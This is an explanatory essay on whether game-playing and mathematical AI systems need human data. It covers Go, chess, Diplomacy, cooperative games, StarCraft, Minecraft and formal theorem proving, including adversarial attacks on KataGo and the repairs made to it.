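Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. During training it also rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study. At 47 hours the corner sequence it played most often was one common in professional play, but it later played a new variation more often.

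AlphaGo Zero learned many of the same ideas as people, presumably because those ideas work, but it learned them in a different order. One example is the ladder, a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, often in a zigzag across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn, because the pattern repeats and a person can picture it continuing to the far edge. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

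The order in which people learn Go therefore reflects how people learn as well as how difficult each skill is. A sequence that is easy for someone who can state a rule and apply it repeatedly may be hard for a network that must work it out from examples. The same difference may explain the most serious failures of self-taught Go programs.

### Was it a blank slate?

DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi in December 2017 with AlphaZero. Researchers later searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that grandmasters could learn. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and no longer relied on Go positions meaning the same thing when rotated or reflected, which isn't true of chess positions. Go was the only one of the three games with a matching network trained on human data. AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish and Elmo, leading programs for chess and shogi, were not controlled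 tests of human data because those programs differed from it in almost every respect.

The AlphaGo Zero paper describes its program as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputes this. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as f(a, r, k, e), a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge and only the most minimal algorithm. AlphaGo Zero had much more than that:

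- Its programmers built in the tree search.
- They gave it the rules and the layout of the board.
- They told it about the symmetries of Go.
- They used convolution, the assumption that Brooks pointed out in image networks, so that a shape learned in one corner of the board is familiar in another.

DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had no game rules or tree search, and Marcus infers that it could not have mastered Go. He suspects that DeepMind tried the system on Go and did not publish the failure, but he offers no evidence for this.

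Silver and colleagues had listed much of this themselves, including the rules, the scoring system, the square grid and the symmetries. They did not count tree search or convolution as knowledge of Go. One can reasonably say that neither is specific to Go, but both were still built in, so the system did not start as a blank slate. The ratings support Marcus on the importance of search. AlphaGo Zero was rated 2,130 points lower when its network played without search, a bigger difference than the one between the first published AlphaGo and the last.

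Later systems have removed some of what Marcus listed. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, kept the tree search but replaced the rules inside it with learned predictions of the consequences of a move that mattered for planning. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did at least as well at Go, and learned Atari games too. Its designers still told it which moves were legal in the actual position on the board. Marcus also wrote that AlphaGo might need retraining from scratch for a board of another size. KataGo, a widely used Go program, now handles many board sizes and several sets of rules with a single network.

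Marcus said he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something with a similar function, could do as well after comparable training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a Go program built on a vision transformer instead and trained only on its own games. It reached roughly the level of the best professionals when it ran 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professional players. But it learned more slowly than a convolutional program and was weaker for the same amount of computing, as Marcus had predicted. KataGo's volunteers have since moved to transformers too, and in September 2026 its website described training with them as fast and healthy. Convolution now seems to be a useful shortcut for learning Go, but not a requirement.

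Marcus's objection is correct, but it concerns priors, not human data. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and its priors were not especially human-like. Marcus doubts that people are born with Monte Carlo tree search, and he calls AlphaZero's built-in structure more specific to games than anything a person plausibly has. He would like AI researchers to consider building in concepts that psychologists have studied in infants, such as objects and causality. AlphaGo Zero shows that well-chosen structure can make a hard problem learnable, but it is not evidence for building in those particular concepts. Marcus grants that his case for them is the weaker half of his argument.

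### What people still contribute to the strongest engines

Today's best programs learn mainly from games and evaluations that machines produced, but people have put some human knowledge back in. David Wu trained his program KataGo by self-play and also gave it hand-made inputs, including one that marks stones a ladder can capture. KataGo therefore doesn't have to work out the ladder pattern, which AlphaGo Zero learned only late in training. Wu also trained it to predict the opponent's next move and who will own each point on the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that Wu's changes made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier self-taught programs such as Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Only some of those changes encode knowledge of Go, so we can't tell how much of the gain in efficiency comes from human ideas about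 the game.

The chess engine Stockfish combines human design with training data from self-play. Its developers say that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and that Stockfish consistently finishes first in engine championships. People wrote its search and still choose the inputs to its neural network, including features that describe threats between pieces. The network is a small, fast type that came from computer shogi. Much of its training data comes from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that follows AlphaZero's method. Leela's team first supplied billions of evaluated positions for Stockfish 14, and by version 18 the Stockfish developers could train on more than 100 billion.

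People designed Stockfish, the leading chess engine, but its evaluation of positions comes largely from machines, including knowledge acquired by a self-taught program. This suggests that it is a mistake to divide chess engines into human and non-human, though it doesn't show that human engineering or self-teaching alone has reached its limit.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

All these comparisons measure average strength. Wang and colleagues looked for KataGo's worst-case performance by training other programs solely to beat it. Each attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from the turns it played itself. During its search, it could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

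The first attacker induced KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it found a deeper problem. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker let KataGo build a large group that formed a ring, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any person. It still won 72% of 50 games at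 ten million simulations per move, when each move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

Human amateurs easily beat the attacker. Yet one of Wang's coauthors, a Go expert, learned its method from its games and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

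Despite this weakness, KataGo beats professionals who play normally. A program can therefore be far above human level on average and still make a mistake that no competent person would. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. They later raised the proportion to a few tenths of a percent and added shapes that online players had discovered. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against this version and against two defences of their own.

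| Target | Simulations per move | Wins for an attacker using rings |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with no training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round experiment, an attacker and a defender took turns improving against each other. The final defender beat every attacker it had trained against, but lost 42% of its games against the next attacker. A person would see only slight differences between the new rings and the old ones, and would find the new ones no harder to handle. Each defence still made attacks harder to mount. One new attacker did well against moderate search, but won only 4% of games when the defender ran 4,096 simulations per move.

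Another attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo without using a ring. It won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to recapture a stone but could not, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo made this mistake even though its network had an input marking exactly which moves that rule made illegal. Training KataGo on one kind of mistake had evidently not protected it from others.

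### Does the lack of human data explain it?

The evidence is mostly against the idea that learning from human games would have prevented these failures, even though people handle these positions easily and the programs that fail on them never learned from people.

Wu's explanation is that a convolutional network, which moves information only between neighbouring points in each layer, could learn to count liberties by passing a running total along the stones, with each stone adding any liberties of its own. This gives the right total for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can circulate and count the same liberties two or three times, so that a group about to die looks safe. Wu supports this by showing that the network's misjudgement goes away when he edits the position to break the ring and leaves the other tactical features in place.

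A better counting method would be harder to learn, and ordinary games rarely require it. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of games. In high-level professional play, a notable case appears only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that professional games contain too few natural examples to train on. At a rate of one in 1,000, a collection of 100,000 human games would include 100 games where large rings matter, while 29 million games of self-play would include 29,000. Ordinary human records would therefore lack these examples much as self-play does, and they contain far fewer games.

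Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce examples together were the cause. The transformer's failure counts against convolution as part of the cause. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never have to correct an error that both sides share. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

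Even if self-play is to blame, it is doubtful that other human data would help. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models, which do learn from human data, also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. KataGo also kept losing after its developers trained it on many examples of rings. It seems to have learned about the shapes it practised on, but not about rings in general.

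The human advantage here looks more like a prior, or a way of learning, than a store of game records. Someone who understands that a liberty is an empty point, and that each point counts once, can handle a ring without having seen one before. Tseng and colleagues note that a person can easily tell a novice how to defend against the attack. KataGo has no way to take in such an explanation. A Go program with a more human-like concept of counting might well have avoided the problem, but this is a guess, because neither team tested one.

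They did not test a program trained on human games either. The obvious experiment is to train an attacker against DeepMind's human-trained counterpart or a similar program. If that program also lost to ring attacks, the lack of human data could not be the main cause of the weakness. If it resisted them, Wu's argument about rare examples would be much weaker.

People have helped to repair KataGo by looking for positions that it misjudged, not by supplying records of ordinary play. None of the remedies that Tseng and colleagues propose uses human games. They suggest finding attacks more efficiently so that a program can train against many more of them, letting the program keep learning while opponents probe it, and replacing self-play against a single opponent with methods that discover a wider range of strategies.

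## Games with human partners or very many possible actions

In Go, chess and shogi, two players have opposite interests, and a program can learn to play such games superbly without knowing anything about people. But a program that has to work with people can be excellent by its own standards and still be a bad partner.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are a special case

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. In a balanced game, that means at least breaking even on average. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. Two players who both use such strategies are in equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing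 strategy alone.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that well-designed self-play can solve any two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. The program needs no model of humans, because in a balanced game the strategy it finds won't lose on average against any opponent.

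An equilibrium strategy guarantees only that a player won't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, playing at random breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit would win every time. Real programs also only approximate an equilibrium strategy, which is why KataGo could beat professionals and still lose to ring attacks.

A program that assumes perfect play is guaranteed at least the score it expects against an opponent, but not with a partner, whose mistakes can lower the score for both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. In a competitive game, the program picks the branch where it expects 3 points against perfect play, and it gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it picks the branch where both players would get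 8 if its partner played perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst result available.

Even a partner who makes no mistakes can be hard to cooperate with if there are several good ways to cooperate. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor. They can both keep left (convention A) or both keep right (convention B), and they score 1 if they match and 0 if they collide. Both conventions are equilibria, and self-play settles on one by chance. If it settles on A and 90% of people use B, the program scores 1 with a copy of itself but only 0.1 with people. More self-play won't help, because the program already gets the maximum score with its copy.

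The program can fix this either by finding out which convention people use or by learning to adjust to whoever it meets. Suppose it meets each person ten times and people stick to their convention.

| Program | Average score with people over ten meetings |
|---|---|
| Always uses A | 0.10 |
| Always uses B | 0.90 |
| Starts with A, then copies its partner | 0.91 |
| Starts with B, then copies its partner | 0.99 |

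In this example, adjusting is worth about as much as knowing what people do, but only because there are just two conventions and a mistake does little harm. Language is the opposite extreme. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues note that programs that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English, and no English speaker could wait for them to try out the alternatives.

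### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy tests both halves of this argument because it has two-player and seven-player versions. Each player commands a European power and tries to control 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another unit's move, even another player's, and it is very hard to win without such help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

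*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained from random weights without any human games. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, too many to list, so DORA uses one network to propose a few plausible actions for each player and another to estimate how good the resulting positions are. An algorithm then computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed actions, and both networks learn from the result.

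The proposing network may never suggest a good action if it assigns that action a low probability. To find such actions, DORA takes one that already looks good, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps the best variation if it improves the result. Trying random actions instead helped very little. The method relies on the prior that good plans tend to resemble other good plans and that nearby units matter most to each other. People probably use the same prior, but so do many search algorithms in other fields.

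In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction that reduces the effect of chance. Its play was still far from a perfect equilibrium, since a program trained only to beat it won 90.5% of their games.

The results were very different in the seven-player version. The researchers put one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another, so a program as good as its opponents would score about 14.3%.

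| One copy of | With six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

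DORA is not simply weak, since six copies of it decisively beat every outside player that joins them. The second training run is the best evidence that conventions are the problem, because it used the same method with a different random start and the two versions still played badly together. A supporting order works only if it matches the other unit's move exactly, so two players who both want to cooperate can fail by choosing different but equally sensible plans.

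Von Neumann's guarantee doesn't apply to Diplomacy. The game is zero-sum, since the seven players' scores always add up to the same total, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. Self-play has succeeded in six-player poker, but poker gives players few chances to cooperate.

### Self-play held close to human play

When a program first imitates people and then trains by self-play, the self-play gradually erases the human conventions it learned. The program that started from human games did well against SearchBot, but Bakhtin and colleagues got their best result by never updating the human-trained network that proposed actions during practice, and by stopping training early.

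Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found a better method, called piKL. It gives each player this goal:

U = u(π) − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's strategy and u is its expected score. τ is a network that imitates people, and D measures how far π departs from τ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). The number λ sets how heavily departures from human play are penalized. As a result, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score.

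Suppose people choose move X 80% of the time and move Y 20% of the time, but Y is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, piKL picks Y 22% of the time, only slightly more than people do. With λ at 0.1 it picks Y 40% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 it almost always picks Y. However good a move is, piKL never picks it if the imitating network gives it zero probability, so piKL keeps one of the risks of a bad prior.

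In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.001), piKL both scored higher and predicted human orders better than the same search with no penalty.

Jacob and colleagues saw something similar in chess and Go when they added a short search to networks that imitate people. Accuracy at predicting the moves of chess players rated just above 1,900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and accuracy at predicting those of Go professionals rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The gains are small, but they show that search can make an imitative network more human-like as well as stronger, presumably because people think ahead too.

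Diplodocus, the program in the 2022 Diplomacy paper, uses this penalty throughout self-play. It draws other players' λ from a range of values to model differences in how closely they follow human habits. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, so in effect it looks for the best reply to players who behave like people.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared it with several other programs in games that mixed many of them together. These four used the same network design:

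| Program | How it used human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Not at all | 13% |
| DNVI | As a starting point only | 15% |
| BRBot | As fixed imitators to train against | 18% |
| Diplodocus (two versions) | As an anchor throughout training | 28% and 29% |

Starting from human games added about two points here, and staying close to them added another 13 or more. The programs also searched differently, so staying close to human games may not explain the whole gap. But when the researchers gave all the programs the same search, the ones that weren't kept close to human play still drifted away from it as training went on.

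Diplodocus then played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Each program played 50 games. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%. The margins of error were around four points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or than the best humans. It is clearer that DORA did poorly, although its method had beaten top players in the two-player version of the game.

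### Cicero and negotiation in English

Cicero plays the full game, in which players negotiate in private between turns. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built it from three main parts:

- A planner predicts what every player will do, using piKL with an imitator that takes the conversation into account. It then picks Cicero's own move.
- A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the plan into messages. The model first learned from internet text and then from human Diplomacy games, 40,408 of which contained nearly 13 million messages.
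- A set of filters removes messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or give away too much.

Cicero learned to judge positions better through self-play, which again penalised it for moving away from human behaviour. In 2022 it played 40 games in an online league. It scored 25.8% on average, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The other players did not know they were playing a program.

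Human data was necessary here, if only because the players wrote in English. The score is weaker evidence of how well Cicero cooperates. It could have come from good tactics, good negotiation or both, and the short negotiating periods probably hid some mistakes. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) addresses this problem by translating messages into the moves they propose and comparing those with the moves players then make. This comparison tests how much Cicero and human players persuade and deceive each other.

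### Do partners need human data, or just variety?

Carroll and colleagues studied cooperation without language. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering soup. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a second program to work well with that imitator.

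Sixty people each played with one of three programs. The program trained with the imitator scored higher than both self-play programs in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The self-play programs played rigidly. In one kitchen they used only one of two pots and stood waiting for soup from it while the human filled the other. In another they acted as if everyone would walk round the room in the same direction, and kept bumping into partners who didn't.

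Carroll and colleagues noted another possible explanation. An imitator behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with it might help by exposing the program to more situations, whether or not the imitator resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because a method that trains with several partners had also failed.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that a program can learn much of what it needs to cooperate with people by training with varied artificial partners. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 partners separately by self-play, so that different partners would settle on different conventions. They saved an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each partner. Then they trained one new program to cooperate with all of these versions. Because the saved versions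 no longer learned, the new program had to do all the adjusting.

In a study with 114 people, teams with this program delivered more soup than teams with any other program, including one trained with a human imitator. People also preferred this program as a partner. When its training partners did not include the unskilled earlier versions, its deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. Training with fallible programs therefore seems to help a program learn to work with fallible people.

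Strouse and colleagues, though, recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and trained the rival method's imitator on half of that data. The result shows that variety can beat a small amount of human data in a small kitchen, where 32 partners may cover most of the sensible ways to cook. It doesn't show that variety would beat a good model of humans, or that it would be enough in Diplomacy.

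The method also has trouble with people who want something other than points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient choice but the human prefers to make tomato soup. Every self-play partner learns to make onion soup, however varied the partners are in other ways. The program has therefore never trained with a partner who wants tomato soup, and it spoils the human's plan. Training partners with different preferences would help, but someone has to decide which preferences to include.

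Another option is to deliberately train partners to differ. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the CoMeDi method looks for conventions that work well when both players follow the same one but badly when they follow different ones. A program trained on the results scored higher on average with people in Overcooked than an expert human partner did, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Its users followed several conventions, and CoMeDi had found more than one of them without seeing human games. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a model of possible partners on simulated players and then adjusting it with a small amount of human data.

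### Hanabi and the newest work on unfamiliar partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Conventions are very important because a hint can convey more than its literal meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would have understood.

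*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the approach used in Diplomacy to Hanabi. It uses piKL to model players of different skill levels, then trains a partner for them that must also stay close to human play. Testing such programs has been difficult because earlier researchers kept their human data and simulated human players private. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers shared simulated players, made by combining imitation with reinforcement learning, that play better than pure imitators while still behaving like people. These players make tests easy to repeat, but a program that does well with a simulated human may still confuse a real one.

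Much of the newest work tries to make programs adjust during a game, like the corridor program that copies its partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a program that estimates which type of strategy its partner is using and adapts its own to match, and reports good results with people in Overcooked. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a program that infers what its partner intends and picks a response from a prepared set. The program relies on a list of concepts chosen in advance to make these inferences, so it can confuse two strategies that the list doesn't separate. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, extended the idea to partners who are sometimes out of sight and tested it with people in one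 of three games. All three programs contain a model of their partner, even where no human data went into it.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that increasing the variety of partners often isn't enough. Their method blocks some situations during training, which forces partners into worse strategies that the program learns to handle. They report that it also works well with human partners.

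*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives programs something closer to a human-like prior. People coordinate partly through joint attention, in which they look at the same thing and know they are both doing so. The method rewards programs for attending to the same prominent objects as their partners. A stranger can see those objects too, so they are a better basis for cooperation than a private signal. The method improved coordination with unknown partners in experiments. If the result holds for human partners, it would be a good example of a human-like prior replacing human data.

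### Exploring when there are too many actions

Even without human partners, human data can help when a game has so many possible actions that a program learning from scratch may never stumble on a reward, as in the calculation with 20 steps. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that earlier programs had dealt with this problem by starting from human games in StarCraft and by using rewards that experts had carefully designed in Dota. DORA's success in two-player Diplomacy shows that neither method is always necessary.

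AlphaStar, which DeepMind published in 2019, plays the war game StarCraft II, where a player has roughly 10²⁶ choices at each step. It began by imitating nearly a million human games. Imitation alone put it above about 84% of ranked players, and reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%. The reinforcement learning stage also penalized it for moving away from human play. According to Jacob and colleagues, its designers wanted the penalty to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity", not to make it a better partner.

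DeepMind also trained versions of AlphaStar with some components removed, and the version without human data was far weaker than the full one. This is better evidence for the value of human data than any result from Go, because it compares versions of the same system. It shows that AlphaStar's learning method depended on human games, given the amount of training DeepMind used. A different method, or more helpful rewards, might not have needed them.

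OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, from self-play without human games, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. Its designers rewarded it for steps such as collecting gold and destroying towers, as well as for winning. They also wrote rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy, and limited the choice of characters. Although each team has five members, the programs controlling them shared all their information, so Bakhtin and colleagues treat the game as equivalent to one with two players. OpenAI Five also did well in mixed teams with people, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that this came more from individual skill than from coordination.

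Minecraft has no opponent to provide steady practice, and finding a diamond takes a long series of steps, from collecting wood and making tools to mining stone and iron and digging deep. OpenAI's VPT (2022) learned from videos of people playing. People first played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses, and a network learned from these recordings to infer which keys players had pressed in other videos. OpenAI used this network to label about 70,000 hours of internet video, trained a program to imitate the players, and then improved it by reinforcement learning until it sometimes made a diamond pickaxe. A program trained with the same rewards from random starting weights learned almost nothing.

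Dreamer, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, found diamonds without learning from human videos. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of its actions, and learns from both real and imagined sequences of events.

| System | Human records | Other help from its designers |
|---|---|---|
| DORA (two-player Diplomacy) | None | Exact rules for planning ahead; a search that changes nearby orders |
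| AlphaStar | Nearly a million games, used throughout training | Practice against a varied group of opponents |
| OpenAI Five | None | Rewards for intermediate achievements; some scripted decisions; fewer characters |
| VPT | About 70,000 hours of video and 2,000 hours of recorded play | Rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe |
| Dreamer | None | Rewards for 12 steps on the way to a diamond; simpler crafting commands; blocks that break faster |

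VPT may still have needed its videos, even though Dreamer succeeded without them. VPT used a mouse and keyboard as people do, so it had to drag items around a screen to make a tool, while Dreamer could make one with a single command. VPT also had to go one step further and turn its diamonds into a pickaxe. We can't tell from these two projects how much of the difference came from Dreamer's world model and how much from its easier version of the game. A fair test would train Dreamer with VPT's controls, once from random weights and once after pretraining on the videos.

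OpenAI Five and Dreamer learned without examples of human play, but their rewards for intermediate steps came from people who already knew which steps led to success. In Minecraft, designers could choose these rewards because players had worked out how to get diamonds long before. For a problem that nobody has solved, a designer may not know which intermediate steps to reward.

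## Mathematical systems trained with little or no human proof data

A program can check a mathematical proof even if no person has ever proved the theorem, so a system can earn a reward on an unsolved problem without hints from a designer. The system still needs problems to work on and some idea of what to try, and most systems have got both from people.

### What a proof checker checks

Lean, the proof checker used for most recent results, is a programming language in which every mathematical statement is a type, meaning a description of a kind of object. A proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a short function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, accepts the function only if its output has the required type.

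People rarely write these objects by hand. They usually apply tactics, small programs that break the current goal into simpler ones, and Lean assembles the proof object from these tactics (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A user can leave a gap by typing "sorry", but then the proof doesn't count as complete.

Lean's kernel checks every proof in the same way, whoever or whatever wrote it. A system that has never seen human mathematics can therefore produce a proof that mathematicians have as much reason to accept as a colleague's. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI systems, adds that the problem must have been translated into Lean correctly. Hubert and colleagues had to repair a standard set of test problems because some statements were false and others contained contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion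 follows from a contradiction, so Lean would have accepted proofs of the contradictory problems that established nothing of interest.

A proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. It accepts a valid proof of 7,316 + 5 = 7,321 just as it accepts a valid proof of a result that mathematicians have wanted for a century. The rules of Go fix the starting position and the winning condition, but as Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, the rules of mathematics don't determine which statement to work on.

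All these systems use axioms or rules that people wrote down. The table ranks them by how much other human material they trained on.

| System | Problems or theorem statements | Proofs | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo (2024) | None | None | None |
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | None | None | None |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | One task, multiplying matrices | None | None |
| Google's prover for HOL Light (2019) | 10,214 theorems to practise on | None | None |
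| AlphaProof (2024) | About 1 million problems | About 300,000 proof steps | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics |
| OpenAI's research models (2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, but almost certainly a great deal |

### Minimo: conjectures and proofs from axioms alone

Minimo, the system that Poesia and colleagues built at Stanford, starts from a language model with random weights, which has read nothing. It repeats this loop:

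1. The model proposes 200 conjectures. A model with random weights would normally produce gibberish, so another program works out which symbols could legally come next and restricts the model to those. The early conjectures are well formed but often false, such as 2 + 1 = 0.
2. The same model guides a tree search for a proof of each conjecture, much as AlphaGo Zero's network guided its search for moves.
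3. The program collects the true statements that each search reached along the way. A failed search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may have proved 2 + 1 = 3, and the program records this as a success on a problem that nobody had set.
4. The model trains on these proofs. It also learns which statements were hard for it to prove, so that it can aim for harder ones in the next round.

The third step was essential because the searches at first proved only 10–20% of the conjectures, and versions that learned from those successes alone ended up proposing only easy problems.

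Over five rounds, the longest proofs of Minimo's own conjectures grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. Poesia and colleagues also tested Minimo on 35 theorems from a classic logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, an online introduction to Lean. A student would meet this material near the start of a logic course. Minimo had never seen either set of problems, but it proved more of both as training went on. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

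Minimo can't save a theorem and use it later as a lemma, so every proof has to start from the axioms, which can make it exponentially longer. Without lemmas to build on, Minimo mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer. In group theory, its conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where multiplying any element by e leaves it unchanged. Mathematicians would have little reason to care about this, so a conjecture's difficulty for the system is a poor guide to how interesting it is. Poesia and colleagues think a better system would need some measure of usefulness to decide which results to keep.

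Minimo shows that learning can start from axioms alone. It provides only limited evidence about how far such learning could go, because five rounds of 200 conjectures is very little practice compared with AlphaGo Zero's millions of games.

### The same prover with and without human proofs

*Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues at Google, 2019) directly tested the value of human proofs. It used HOL Light, an older proof checker with a large library of theorems in areas such as topology, complex analysis and measure theory. The library includes the fundamental theorem of calculus, and much of it is at the level of a mathematics degree. At each step, the prover had to choose a tactic and some premises, meaning earlier theorems for the tactic to use. It had about 10,000 premises to choose from on average.

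The prover attempted the training theorems, learned from any proofs it found, and tried again. Without human proofs, it found so few proofs of its own at the start that it had almost nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues solved this by adding premises that shared unusual symbols with the goal, as a simple search engine would. A symbol that appears in n out of N theorems gets a weight of log(N/n). In a library of 10,000 theorems, a symbol that appears in only ten counts about ten times as much as one that appears in half.

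Most of the added premises were irrelevant, but the tactics could still work with a few irrelevant ones. One important tactic succeeded 97% of the time with four random extra premises, but only 6% with 32. After each success, the program removed every premise that the proof didn't need, so that the network wouldn't learn to include them.

| How the prover trained | Share of 3,225 new theorems proved |
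|---|---|
| Imitating human proofs only | 49.95% |
| Reinforcement learning, no human proofs, no help with premises | 7.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no human proofs, help with premises | 56.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with human proofs, no help with premises | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with human proofs, help with premises | 59.9% |

Human proofs added 52.5 percentage points when the prover had no help choosing premises, but only 3.6 points when a simple hand-written rule helped it choose them. The rule replaced nearly all the benefit of the human proofs, as we would expect if the proofs mainly help a learner find its first successes. The rule is a prior, but hardly a specifically human one, because it assumes only that theorems about the same unusual things are likely to be relevant to each other.

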